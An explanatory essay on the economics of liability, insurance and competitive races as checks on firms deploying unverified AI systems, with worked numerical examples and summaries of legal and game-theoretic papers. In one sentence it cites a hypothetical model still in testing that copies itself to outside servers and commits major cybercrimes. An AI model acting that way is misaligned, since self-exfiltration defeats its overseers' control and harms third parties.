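# Commercial pressure, liability and insurance as checks on deploying unverified AI systems

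## When a firm pays for a failure it could have prevented

Liability and insurance both charge a firm for the harm its products do to other people. Under liability, the firm pays after the harm occurs, either because a court orders damages or because the firm settles the claim first. Under insurance, the firm pays an insurer a regular premium in advance to cover such bills, and the insurer can set the premium by how likely the bills are. Both matter for artificial intelligence (AI) because a firm that releases an AI system keeps the revenue and pays for the testing, while other people may bear much of the damage if the system fails. Economists call such damage an external cost.

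A firm that is ready to sell an AI agent for paying invoices must decide whether to verify it first. Verification means producing evidence, by testing, audit or proof, that a system will behave within stated bounds in its intended use. Here the firm might run the agent on thousands of forged and garbled invoices and count the wrong payments. Testing lowers the risk only if the firm then fixes the faults it finds or holds the product back. If the firm deploys the agent without adequate evidence of this sort, the system is unverified. It may well be safe, but nobody has good grounds for saying so. Control covers measures that contain the harm from a system even if it misbehaves, such as monitoring, access limits, shutdown or, in this case, a daily cap on the agent's payments.

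Often two firms share the decision. The developer builds the AI model and the deployer uses it in a product or business, though one company can do both. The developer knows how it trained the model, while the deployer knows which invoices will arrive and what a wrong payment would cost.

In a hypothetical example, an unverified system has a 5% chance of a failure that would cost other people $100m. Verification costs $2m and cuts that chance to 1%. Expected harm (the probability of a loss times its size) falls from $5m to $1m, so the firm can spare others $4m in expected harm by spending $2m. A failure is preventable if precautions costing less than the expected harm they avert would have avoided it, and this failure qualifies. Control would also help, but each precaution reduces the benefit of the other. A payment cap that halved the loss would avert $2.5m of expected harm on the unverified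 system but only $0.5m on the verified one.

So far the firm has no financial reason to spend the $2m. If it never pays for harm to others, verification costs money and brings no return. Any delay is even more expensive when a rival is close to release, a pressure economists study with models of races.

### Reasonable care and strict liability

Tort law lets people sue those who harm them, even if they have no contract with them. Its ordinary rule is negligence, under which a firm pays only for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that AI developers in the United States already owe this duty of care, without any new statute, to everyone whom their activities foreseeably put at risk. Under strict liability, a firm pays for harm it caused even if it took every reasonable precaution.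 American courts apply that rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas. Van der Merwe and colleagues think it conceivable that the most powerful AI systems could qualify, but they add that courts are slow to add activities to the list. Product liability, which covers makers and sellers of defective products, combines negligence and strict liability in proportions that vary from state to state. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found little case law on whether software is a product, though courts usually seemed to treat it as one only if it formed part of a physical object.

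Judges often decide what care was reasonable by weighing the risk against the burden of avoiding it. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, Learned Hand (1947) expressed this as a formula, under which an owner is liable if the burden of adequate precautions (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) times the gravity of the injury (L). The case concerned a barge that broke loose in New York harbor in January 1944 and sank with its cargo of flour, twenty-one hours after its attendant had gone ashore. Had he been aboard, he could have called over two nearby tugs, whose pumps would have kept it afloat. Hand did not assign numbers to B, P or L, but he held that in a crowded wartime harbor the owner should have kept a man aboard during working hours. The owner therefore had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

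It is sounder to compare the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it averts than with the whole expected loss, as the Hand formula does when read literally. In the example, the whole expected loss is $5m, but verification averts only $4m of it because a 1% chance of failure remains. A verification programme costing $4.5m would therefore seem obligatory under the literal formula, even though it would cost more than it saved.

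Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, gives a table comparing the cost of care with the harm it prevents. An accident costs 100. With no care its probability is 15%; moderate care costs 3 and lowers it to 10%; high care costs 6 and lowers it to 8%. Adding the cost of care to the expected loss gives totals of 15, 13 and 14. Moderate care is best, because high care costs 3 more and reduces the expected loss by only 2. Reasonable care in this sense is less than the greatest possible care. Shavell argues that judges weigh risk and burden by a rough sense of fairness, and that the results look as if they had done this calculation.

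Courts also look to safety statutes, industry standards and custom, so a plaintiff has less to cite when hardly anyone in the industry verifies their systems. Custom does not always decide the case, though. Hand cites an 1843 ruling against a schooner that broke loose in Provincetown harbor with nobody aboard, even though leaving ships empty was the custom there.

The table below gives the firm's own expected cost in the example (verification plus damages) if courts make no mistakes and treat verification as reasonable care.

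| Rule | Firm skips verification | Firm verifies |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $2m |
| Negligence | $5m | $2m |
| Strict liability | $5m | $3m |

Verification is the cheaper choice for the firm under either liability rule. Some $1m of expected harm remains after verification, and victims bear it under negligence while the firm bears it under strict liability. Who bears it affects what Shavell calls the activity level, which is how much a firm acts, as distinct from its care level, which is how much precaution it takes each time. Suppose each new version of the agent brings the firm $2.5m before verification and damages. Under negligence the firm makes $0.5m per release and keeps releasing. Under strict liability it would lose $0.5m per release, so it stops. Stopping is right if $2.5m is the full benefit of a release, but van der Merwe and colleagues note that AI development can also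 benefit people who pay the developer nothing. If each release were worth a further $2m to them, strict liability would block a product worth $1.5m more than its full cost. This is a serious argument for negligence, but it weakens as the harm that remains after reasonable care grows.

### What insurance does to the incentive

A firm can transfer the risk of such bills to an insurer, which charges a premium and promises to pay losses of an agreed kind. The deductible is the first part of a loss, which the firm still pays itself. The limit is the most the policy will pay, and an exclusion is a kind of loss it doesn't cover. Insurers can keep their promises because most buyers have no claim in a given year, and their premiums cover the few who do. This stops working when losses are correlated, meaning that many claims arise at once from one cause. If a fault in one widely used model harms a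 thousand buyers together, too few unharmed buyers remain to cover their claims. Insurers protect themselves against bad years by buying insurance from other insurers, which is called reinsurance. The total cover that insurers are able and willing to sell for a risk is called capacity.

Insurance can also weaken safety. Suppose the firm in the example is strictly liable and insures the whole $100m at a premium that is the same whether or not it verifies. Verification then saves the firm nothing. This is moral hazard, the reduced incentive to take care when someone else pays for the loss. A risk-rated premium restores the incentive because it falls when the buyer takes precautions that lower the expected loss. Leaving aside the insurer's expenses and profit, the premium would be $5m for the unverified system and $1m for the verified one, so the firm would again spend $2m to save $4m. Shavell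 (2005) derives the general result in *Liability for Accidents*: if insurers can observe the buyer's care and set premiums accordingly, even a fully insured buyer chooses the level of care that minimizes the combined cost of precautions and expected harm.

Insurers cannot always observe how careful a firm is, and an outsider may find an AI developer's tests hard to judge. Insurers usually respond by leaving part of the loss with the buyer, but it is easy to underestimate how large that part must be. With a $10m deductible, verification saves the firm only 4% of that amount, or $0.4m. The deductible would have to exceed $50m before verification was worth its $2m cost. A low limit on cover can give the firm a stronger incentive to verify. If the policy covers only the first $25m, the firm faces the other $75m itself, and verification saves it $3m, provided it has $75m to lose.

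*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists further tools: insurers can monitor their customers, refuse cover to those who skip certain precautions, or pay for safety research. Trout works for an AI insurer and so has a stake in the question, but the paper's central point limits the case for insurance. Insurance can improve care only where something already keeps firms from acting on the full cost of the harm, because a firm that takes the whole $4m into account will verify without an insurer's help.

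### From the failure to the release date

The $4m will affect the firm's decision only if people notice the harm, trace it to the firm and prove the case in court. The firm must also have the money to pay, and the people who set the release date must take the expected bill into account.

Harm that software causes at a distance is hard to notice and trace. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a thief who uses an AI system to steal a victim's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose system it was. If she does, she may face several firms, including the developer, another firm that adapted the model, and the deployer, each of which can blame the others.

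Courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if it was more likely than not the cause of the harm. Shavell explains that firms can escape liability under this rule when nobody can tell which of several was responsible. If five models are equally likely to have written the code that did the damage, each developer has a 20% chance of being the cause, and none pays. Liability then gives developers who foresee this no reason to take care. Courts have sometimes made each defendant pay in proportion to the chance that it was the cause, which here would be a fifth of the loss.

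Under negligence, the plaintiff must also show what reasonable testing would have been. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that this is a technical question on which many of the leading experts have close ties to the companies. They also raise the possibility that a developer may avoid investigating or recording risks for fear that the records will later help a plaintiff. Verification consists of producing such evidence, so badly designed liability could discourage verification when it should encourage it.

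Modest weaknesses add up quickly. Suppose, under strict liability, that people notice 80% of failures, trace 80% of those and prove 80% of the resulting cases. Damages then follow about half of all failures, and the firm's $4m benefit from verification shrinks to $2.05m, barely more than verification costs. At 75% for each step, the benefit falls to $1.7m, and a firm that considers only its own finances skips the tests. Under negligence, verification pays for itself if damages follow just two failures in five, because a firm that verifies avoids the entire $5m. That advantage disappears if courts cannot tell careful firms from careless ones.

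A firm also cannot pay the full $100m it could owe if its assets are worth less than that. Such a firm is judgment-proof, and others bear part of the risk.

Even when a firm is liable for failures, the manager who decides whether to verify a system may have little reason to do so. Nineteen unverified releases in twenty would end without a failure, so a manager who skips verification will most likely save $2m and have no failure to explain. If a failure does occur, years or even decades can pass between the filing of a claim and a final judgment. Trout quotes the scholar John Downer, who observes that managers hold their posts for a few years and answer to quarterly earnings, so their incentives are poorly suited to preventing rare, large disasters. An insurance premium puts part of the cost of a possible future failure into the current budget. Trout concedes that insurers can face the same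 pressure, since an underwriter, the employee who accepts and prices risks, can gain from approving policies now and leave the losses to a successor.

### Customers, third parties and the size of losses

Courts matter less when a firm harms its own customers, who chose to buy or use the system, than when it harms third parties, who had no dealings with the firm. Customers who know the risk subtract their expected loss from what they will pay. If the $100m in the example fell on them, they would together pay $4m more for the verified system, and the firm would verify even if it expected no lawsuit. Shavell shows that if buyers know only the average risk of such systems and cannot tell one firm's product from another's, a firm that verifies cannot charge more for it, and without liability no firm takes care. Third parties cannot put pressure on the firm by refusing to buy. They do have one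 advantage over customers, whose contracts can in some cases limit the care the firm owes them.

The size and frequency of losses matter separately. A hundred losses of $50,000 add up to $5m, which is also the expected loss from a 5% chance of losing $100m. Trout's examples of small, frequent AI harms include a user acting on a model's bad advice and a model reproducing a stranger's copyrighted work. When such losses recur, the firm and its insurer can use the record to estimate the risk. But liability can fail to make the firm take care if suing costs victims more than they lost. In a numerical example from Shavell, spending 1 on care would cut the chance of a loss of 100 from certainty to 1%, but a lawsuit would cost the victim 200, so no victim sues and the injurer takes no care.

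Somebody will sue over a catastrophe. Trout sets the threshold for one at $100m, so the failure in the example is right at the boundary, and gives two cases: a coding agent that introduces a bug and shuts down a customer's core platform, and a model still in testing that copies itself to outside servers and commits major cybercrimes. A firm facing such risks has few or no past losses to learn from, people often treat very small probabilities as zero, and damages may exceed everything the firm owns. When the victims are third parties, customers don't demand a lower price to account for the risk either. Trout sees the most room for insurers to improve care in these cases, but insurance policies typically exclude them.

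## Economic models of competition and verification

Suppose the firm in the example, which has so far had the market to itself, now has one rival with a similar invoice agent, and loses $2.5m in profit to that rival during the months it spends on testing. Verification still averts $4m of expected harm, but it now costs the firm $4.5m, including $2m for the tests and $2.5m in lost profit. The firm therefore skips verification, even under strict liability with courts that make no mistakes.

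Most of the $2.5m the firm loses is a transfer to its rival. The only loss to society is to buyers, who have to wait for the firm's product or settle for the rival's. Verification still costs society little more than $2m and averts $4m in losses.

The rival has the same choice to make. The table gives the firm's expected cost under strict liability, after adding or subtracting the $2.5m.

| | Rival verifies | Rival skips |
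|---|---|---|
| Firm verifies | $3m | $5.5m |
| Firm skips | $2.5m | $5m |

Skipping verification is $0.5m cheaper for each firm whatever its rival does, so both skip and each expects to pay $5m. If both verified, they would release later by the same amount, neither would take sales from the other, and each would pay $3m. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. A rule that makes both firms verify reduces their combined cost from $10m to $6m, and is worth having unless the later release costs buyers and firms more than the $4m it saves. To make both firms verify, the penalty for skipping only has to exceed $0.5m. But a rule that binds only one firm still makes that firm give up $2.5m.

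Negligence works better than strict liability here, at least in theory. A firm that verifies owes no damages, so verifying costs it $4.5m and saves it $5m. The margin is thin, and the incentive holds only if a firm that skips verification has to pay damages after more than nine in ten failures. The court must also exclude the $2.5m of lost profit from the burden of precaution. If it included the lost profit, the burden would be $4.5m against $4m of averted harm, and the court would excuse the firm for not verifying.

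### When rivals can agree to verify

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, analyse the general version of this game. All three worked at OpenAI, one of the competing developers. In their version a firm cooperates if it keeps its investment in safety at an acceptable level, and defects if it does not. It receives *a* if both firms cooperate, *b* if it alone cooperates, *c* if it alone defects and *d* if both defect. If the firm thinks its rival will cooperate with probability *p*, it should cooperate when

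*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Five changes make cooperation more likely: more trust (a higher *p*), a better result when both firms cooperate, a smaller loss for a firm that cooperates alone, a smaller gain for a firm that defects alone, and a worse result when both defect.

In the example, a firm's trust that its rival will verify makes no difference, since verifying costs $0.5m more whatever the rival does. Trust would matter if bad publicity cost a firm $1m for being the only one to skip. Skipping alone would then cost $3.5m instead of $2.5m. With these numbers, a firm will verify if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do so. Askell and colleagues point out that such trust reinforces itself, as does its loss, because a firm that visibly invests in safety, or visibly stops, gives its rival a reason to do the same.

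Liability and regulation make it less profitable to defect, and buyers who pay more for safe products make it more profitable to cooperate. Askell and colleagues think these incentives are the most likely reason drug companies, which also gain by reaching the market early, do not race each other to the bottom on safety. Regulators, courts and customers already make drug companies pay for much of the harm from an unsafe drug. Askell and colleagues expect these incentives to be weaker in AI, where buyers and regulators find it hard to judge how safe a system is and much of the harm may fall on third parties.

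Firms can also police themselves, but they seem to need an outside body that can punish them. Askell and colleagues compare Responsible Care, a programme of the American chemical industry, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants. The nuclear scheme has the better reputation, possibly because it has an agreement with the government's nuclear regulator, which can impose sanctions. AI companies could avoid a national rule fairly easily by moving abroad.

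Real rivals compete repeatedly, and a firm that expects to face the same competitor at every release has a reason to cooperate now, to earn trust and avoid retaliation. But an agreement to verify would be harder to keep than the table suggests, because firms can verify more or less thoroughly, may underinvest without realizing it, and often cannot tell whether the other side has kept its word.

The $2.5m is an assumption. Askell and colleagues say they analyse pessimistic cases, in which the first firm to market has at least a moderate advantage. That firm may lock in customers and buy up scarce talent, data and hardware. But a later entrant can copy the leader's research and learn from the market's reaction, and some business scholars argue that these advantages usually outweigh those of being first. In the example, verification under strict liability saves more than it costs once the cost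 of delay falls below $2m. In a race that never ends, a leader also has less reason to trade safety for speed if it is well ahead of the second firm.

### A race with one winner

The pressure grows when only one competitor can win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world.

There are *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random from 0 to a maximum *µ*, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, in which case every team receives 0. If the AI works, the winner receives 1 and every other team receives 1 − *e*, where *e* stands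 for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The value of *µ* measures how much skill matters. Going from complete safety to no precautions adds one point to a team's score, which is a lot if capabilities range from 0 to 1 and very little if they range from 0 to 50.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. They do this for three cases: teams know nobody's capability, including their own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows everyone's.

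The calculation is shortest for teams that know nothing. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* to it, and letting an equally careful rival win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so it gains *se* each time the cut turns a loss into a win. The cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the races the team would have won anyway, which are one in *n*. The gain *εse*/*µ* equals the cost *ε*/*n* when

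*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. It rises with enmity and the number of teams, and it falls as skill becomes more important.

A team that knows only its own capability *x* chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take more risks than strong ones. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level *s* depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. The second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ. Overtaking gives it slightly less than *s* − Δ on average, while letting the leader win gives it *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking stops being worthwhile once the leader lowers its safety level to *s* = Δ/*e*.

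These formulas give the following chances of disaster when *µ* = 2.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 18.8% | 22.9% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20.0% | 44.4% | 45.2% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60.0% | 66.7% | 67.2% |

Surprisingly, the risk rises as the teams learn more. If two teams with *e* = 1 know nothing, a team that lowers its safety from 1 to 0.9 raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 55%, but it also adds a 10% risk of disaster to the half of all races it would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk cancel out, so both teams stay at complete safety. A team that learns its capability is only 0.5 out of a possible 2 will seldom win, so it has less to gain from caution than from improving its chances, and it lowers its safety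 to 0.25. When both teams know everything, the danger comes from close races. If the leader is only 0.2 ahead, the other team, which gains nothing from the leader's success, will accept almost any risk to overtake it. The leader is secure only when its own safety has fallen to 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster.

As skill becomes more important, the risk of disaster falls much faster when teams know only their own capability than when they have full information. In the first case, a disaster requires even the best team, and therefore every team, to be weak. Teams with full information take risks whenever the top two are close in capability.

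One exception is that full information can be safer than knowing only one's own capability when skill and enmity both count for little. With two teams and both *µ* and *e* at 0.5, the risk is 66.7% with full information and 77.8% when teams know only their own capability. Another exception is that more teams can reduce risk. If *µ* = 10, *e* = 1 and teams know only their own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because it becomes less likely that all of them are weak.

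Askell and colleagues want firms to be more open, which is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' paper because the two deal with different information. Learning how careful a rival is can help to stop a race, while learning how strong it is can start one. Openness about test results is therefore useful as long as it reveals more about safety than about progress, though the two are hard to separate. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can undermine trust, and they suggest encouraging teams to merge, which for companies would have to comply with antitrust law.

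The model exaggerates when applied to ordinary products. The second and third firms to sell an invoice agent still find customers. In the model, every team, including the winner, receives 0 if the race ends in disaster, but one firm's failure in an ordinary market doesn't ruin its competitors. The model also assumes that all teams are equally hostile to each other, and it leaves out buyers, regulators and courts.

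Liability would make the winner's payoff negative after a disaster, and the same method can be used to calculate the effect on safety. When two teams know nothing, with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5. If the winner must also pay damages worth half the prize after a disaster, that level rises to about 0.83, and if the damages equal the whole prize, both teams choose complete safety. Liability can therefore work even in a race with one winner, provided the winner can pay. Askell and colleagues doubt that it could work for the most extreme failures, because someone has to be able to enforce a judgment against the company afterwards.

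### When checking costs more than doing

Firms can verify too little even if nobody is racing them. In February 2026 the economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, set out a model in which AI makes it cheap to do a task but not to check it. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) They use these symbols:

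| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *i* | a task, numbered from 0 to 1 by how hard it is to automate |
| *K_C* | the computing power and reusable knowledge available for automation |
| *w* | the wage of a human worker |
| *t_fb*(*i*) | feedback latency: how long it takes to find out whether the work was right |
| *S_nm* | the experience that human checkers have built up |
| *B* | the most a deployer will pay to verify a task |
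| *L_a* | the amount of work that AI agents do |
| *s_v* | the share of that work that people can afford to verify |
| *τ* | alignment: how closely the agents follow human intentions, from 0 to 1 |

A firm automates a task if the cost of doing so, *i*/*K_C*, is less than the wage *w*. It can afford to verify the result if the cost of verification, *w* × *t_fb*(*i*)/*S_nm*, is less than *B*. The formula includes the feedback latency, *t_fb*(*i*), because whoever approves a piece of work remains responsible for it until any mistake comes to light, which takes milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture capital investment.

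More computing power lowers the cost of automation but not the cost of verification. Suppose that *w*, *B* and *S_nm* all equal 1 and that *t_fb*(*i*) = 2*i*, so that tasks which are harder to automate also take longer to judge. People can then afford to verify the easier half of all tasks. If *K_C* is 0.4, firms automate 40% of tasks and can afford to verify all of them. If *K_C* doubles to 0.8, firms automate 80% of tasks but cannot afford to verify three-eighths of those. Catalini and colleagues call this range of tasks the "Runaway Risk Zone".

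They also expect the capacity to check AI's work to shrink. People learn to judge work by doing it, and automation takes away the routine jobs in which juniors learn. In the model, experience settles at (*T_m* + *T_sim*)/*d*, where *T_m* is time spent on work that AI could measure and learn, *T_sim* is time spent on deliberate practice, and *d* is the rate at which experience fades. If total practice falls by a fifth, so does experience. In the numerical example, people can then afford to verify only 40% of tasks, and half of the automated work goes unchecked. The remaining experts also speed up the process, because their corrections become training data for the next system.

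This part of the argument depends on human checkers remaining the bottleneck, which they may not be if AI can check AI. Catalini and colleagues reply that two similar systems tend to make the same mistakes, so a firm may believe it has verified much more than it has. Errors probably do overlap, but they assume the overlap is large without measuring it. Many tasks are also far easier to check than to do, such as proving a theorem. For others, better logs and monitoring can shorten the wait for feedback.

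The claim that firms verify too little rests on a separate argument, which holds however expensive checking becomes. Harm comes from work that is both unverified and out of line with what people wanted, and the model measures it as

*X_A* = (1 − *τ*)(1 − *s_v*)*L_a*.

A deployer pays a price *ℓ* for each unit of this harm, through damages, insurance premiums or lost reputation. It chooses the verification budget *B* that minimizes the cost of verification, *C*(*B*), plus *ℓX_A*. At the best budget, the last dollar of verification saves exactly one dollar of expected payments:

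*C*′(*B*) = *ℓ*(1 − *τ*)*L_a* × *s_v*′(*B*).

The mark ′ means the change from a small increase in *B*. If *ℓ* rises, verification saves the firm more, so the budget rises. The budget also rises if the firm deploys more agents, and falls if the agents are better aligned. If *ℓ* is zero, the right-hand side contains no benefit to justify spending, so the budget falls to the lowest feasible level.

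To compare this with what is best for society, Catalini and colleagues add that one firm's verification helps others, because it produces tools, precedents and knowledge that they can use. Each firm chooses an effort *v* at a cost *κ*(*v*) that rises ever more steeply, and the efforts of all firms add up to *V*. If a firm takes into account only a fraction *ϑ* of the total harm that its effort prevents, it stops where

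*κ*′(*v*) = *ϑ*(1 − *τ*)*L_a* × (the increase in *s_v* from a little more *V*).

A planner who cared about all the harm would set *ϑ* to 1. A smaller *ϑ* makes the right-hand side smaller, and since each further unit of effort costs more than the one before, the firm makes less effort, as long as verification doesn't become more productive as it increases. In the simplest case, where the cost rises with the square of effort and each unit of effort verifies the same amount of work, effort is proportional to *ϑ*, so a firm that takes a quarter of the loss into account makes a quarter of the effort the planner would choose.

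Full liability wouldn't bring *ϑ* to 1. A firm that pays for all the harm from its own agents still gets nothing for making other firms' agents safer, so it would verify enough to protect itself but less than would be best for everyone. In the invoice example, verification is all or nothing, so it stops at a threshold instead of declining gradually. Without the rival, the firm verifies if it bears at least half of the $4m.

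Catalini and colleagues also model a race, this time between countries. They describe this whole part of their paper as a sketch and leave the full formal treatment to a later version. Each country's security is *m_i* − *ψm_j*, where *m_i* and *m_j* are its own and its rival's AI capability and *ψ* measures the rivalry between them. If alignment work slows progress, each country cuts it to the minimum. That follows almost directly from the formula, which has no term for safety, so a country would make the same cut with no rivalry (*ψ* = 0). Armstrong and colleagues' result is more telling, because the teams in their model lose everything in a disaster and still take the risk.

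### Buyers who can see how safe a product is

The best case for competition starts with customers, who have little role in any of these models. A firm with a safer product can charge more for it or win business from its rivals. Where customers bear the harm and know the risk, this gives the firm the same reason to be careful in a crowded market as in a monopoly. Trout traces this result to Shavell's early models. The economists Andrew Daughety and Jennifer Reinganum, who have reviewed this field, write that the result lets governments settle competition policy without worrying about product liability. Shavell and A. Mitchell Polinsky go further and argue that market forces can partly or even wholly replace liability for harm to customers.

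Rivals can even spend too much on safety. Suppose customers of the invoice agent bear the harm and would pay $4m more for a verified system, which would also win the firm $1m of profit from its competitor. The firm would then spend up to $5m to avert $4m of harm. If the rival does the same, the $1m cancels out and both have overspent. Economists call this business stealing, and it works in the opposite direction to the $2.5m cost of delay. Which effect is larger depends on whether customers care more about getting a product early or getting a safe one. In the studies that Trout reviews, it also depends on how similar the products are. Firms tend to take too much care when buyers can easily switch between products. Otherwise, each firm behaves more like a monopolist and cuts back on care to increase its profit.

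All of this requires buyers to know which product is safer. Trout summarizes work by Daughety and Reinganum showing that the less customers can see about safety, the further firms' care tends to fall below the best level, which increases the need for liability. If firms can prove their safety by other means, such as an outside test, more liability has mixed effects and can make things worse.

Buyers cannot easily judge whether an AI system is safe. Askell and colleagues compare AI systems to aviation software, which passengers cannot inspect, and note that neural networks (the kind of program behind current AI) are hard to interpret even for those who build them. A developer may also overestimate its system's safety, in which case neither its customers nor its lawyers will prompt it to test more. Waiting to see which systems fail protects nobody from the first failure, and some failures may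 be irreversible. Catalini and colleagues predict that cheap, unchecked agents will drive out verified ones if buyers can't tell them apart.

Reputation can partly make up for missing information, since a firm known for accidents loses customers. This works less well as the number of competitors grows and their products become more alike. Easy switching therefore weakens reputation as a protection where safety is hidden, even though it gives firms a reason to compete on safety that customers can see.

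### Research that rivals can copy

Much of the cost of safety comes before the first sale and does not depend on how many copies a firm sells. Daughety and Reinganum show that this is another way for competition to reduce care, because each firm in a crowded market has fewer sales over which to recover the cost. Suppose customers bear the harm from the invoice agent and can see which systems are verified. A firm with the whole market can spend $2m on tests and charge its customers $4m more in total. If four firms share the market equally, each still needs $2m of tests but can charge its customers only $1m more, so none of them verifies.

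If every system needs its own tests, it is right that no firm runs them, since four sets would cost $8m and avert $4m of harm. But testing is worthwhile overall if it produces something that all four firms can use, such as a reliable way of catching forged invoices, because one firm could then spend $2m and avert the whole $4m. That firm would get back $1m at most, while its rivals would become just as safe without spending anything. Economists call these benefits to rivals spillovers. Spillovers also weaken business stealing, because a firm cannot win customers with a safety improvement that its rivals copy straight away.

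Liability matters more when the victims are third parties. In the simplest models, liability is sufficient and competition does not reduce care. Trout's review finds that this changes if safety research is expensive to start and easy to copy, or if a firm earns more by spending the money on something else. In the last case, a race between firms can again reduce care. A firm with a strong position to win or defend will spend more on research, but whether it does more or less safety research depends on which kind of research gives it the larger advantage. Courts can also cause problems by holding every firm to one standard of care, because a firm that could be safer at little cost has no reason to exceed the standard.

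There is little evidence on how much these effects matter in practice. Trout cites a study by Stephen Farber and Robert Martin, which found that firms in more concentrated industries invested more in pollution control, and later work by Daniel Simon and Jeffrey Prince that contradicts it.

Insurance helps more with shared research than with the race. An insurer that covers all four firms can pay for the $2m of research once and benefit from fewer claims from all of them, though Trout notes that competing insurers seldom cooperate on such work. Accurate premiums don't change the race, because verification still costs the firm $4.5m and saves it $4m, as it would under strict liability. An insurer would change the firm's decision by refusing to cover either firm until that firm had verified its system. As Trout observes, an insurer doesn't care which of its customers wins the market. The condition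 would bind both firms like a rule, as long as neither could release its agent without insurance or find a less demanding insurer.

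## Economic models of liability and insurance

With the cost of delay set aside, the firm's choice depends on how much of the expected harm comes back to it as damages. Let *q* be that share. Verification costs $2m and averts $4m of expected harm, so under strict liability the firm verifies only if

*q* × $4m > $2m,

which requires *q* to exceed one half. Under negligence, as before, two-fifths is enough.

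### Why firms pay for less harm than they cause

The value of *q* is lower when victims never learn what harmed them or when courts cannot tell which of several firms was the cause. But *q* can fall below one half even if every victim knows whom to sue and can prove the case. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that tort law is poorly equipped for damage to an election or to public debate, where nobody suffers an injury or loses property. Judges sometimes limit a company's liability for very large losses because they think an enormous bill would be unfair. A developer may also owe nothing when a criminal misuses its model, because courts generally excuse a firm for misuse it could not have foreseen. Foreseeability is vague enough that judges can interpret it to reach the result they think fair.

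Contracts can lower *q* further. Suppose $30m of the $100m loss falls on customers who have signed away their right to sue, and another $25m is of a kind the law doesn't compensate. The firm then owes at most $45m. Verification would save it $1.8m, so it skips the tests.

The waiver does less damage if customers understand the risk. They would pay $1.2m more for a verified system, bringing the firm's total benefit to $3m, so the firm would still verify. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), their comments on a report about AI policy, the law professor Gabriel Weil and Mackenzie Arnold would let developers, users and intermediary firms divide liability by contract. They make an exception for third parties, who have no chance to bargain over the risk.

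Dividing liability between firms also weakens the incentive to test. If a court makes the developer and the deployer each pay half the loss, and $2m of testing would reduce that loss by $4m, each firm would save only $2m and so gain nothing by paying for the tests alone. A contract that shares the cost of testing would leave both better off.

A court that knew *q* could make up for the shortfall by awarding more than the loss. If only four failures in ten lead to damages, an award of two and a half times the loss restores the full $4m incentive, though the firm would need $250m to pay it.

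### When a firm can owe more than it owns

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, models a firm with assets *y* that could cause a larger harm *h*. The firm chooses how much to spend on care, *x*, and the probability of an accident, *p*(*x*), falls as *x* rises. It can lose no more than it owns, so it minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*y*. It stops adding care when the last dollar saves it exactly one dollar:

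−*p*′(*x*)*y* = 1.

For society, the last dollar should avert one dollar of harm:

−*p*′(*x*)*h* = 1.

Each dollar spent on care lowers the risk by less than the one before, so a firm whose assets *y* are less than the harm *h* stops spending too early. The fewer assets the firm has, the less it spends on care, and a firm with very few assets spends nothing.

If the firm in the example has only $40m in assets, it can lose at most $40m from a failure that costs others $100m. Verification cuts the chance of that loss by four percentage points, which is worth $1.6m to the firm, so it skips the $2m tests even if courts catch every failure (*q* = 1). Verification would pay for itself only if the firm had more than $50m in assets. Trout cites studies of environmental damage that find strong evidence of this effect.

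Limited assets also encourage firms to do too much of a risky activity. Suppose again that each release brings the firm $2.5m before verification and damages. With $40m in assets, the firm expects to pay $2m in damages for an unverified release, so it keeps $0.5m. Its victims bear another $3m in expected losses, uncompensated. In Shavell's own example, an electric utility with $100m in assets may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it can lose only $100m.

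Negligence gives a firm with limited assets a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does, because a firm that takes reasonable care owes nothing under negligence. With $45m in assets, our firm would expect to pay $2.25m under negligence if it skipped verification, so it would verify. Under strict liability, verification would reduce its expected payment by only $1.8m, so it would not verify. The advantage covers a narrow range, since negligence also fails to motivate verification once the firm's assets drop below $40m.

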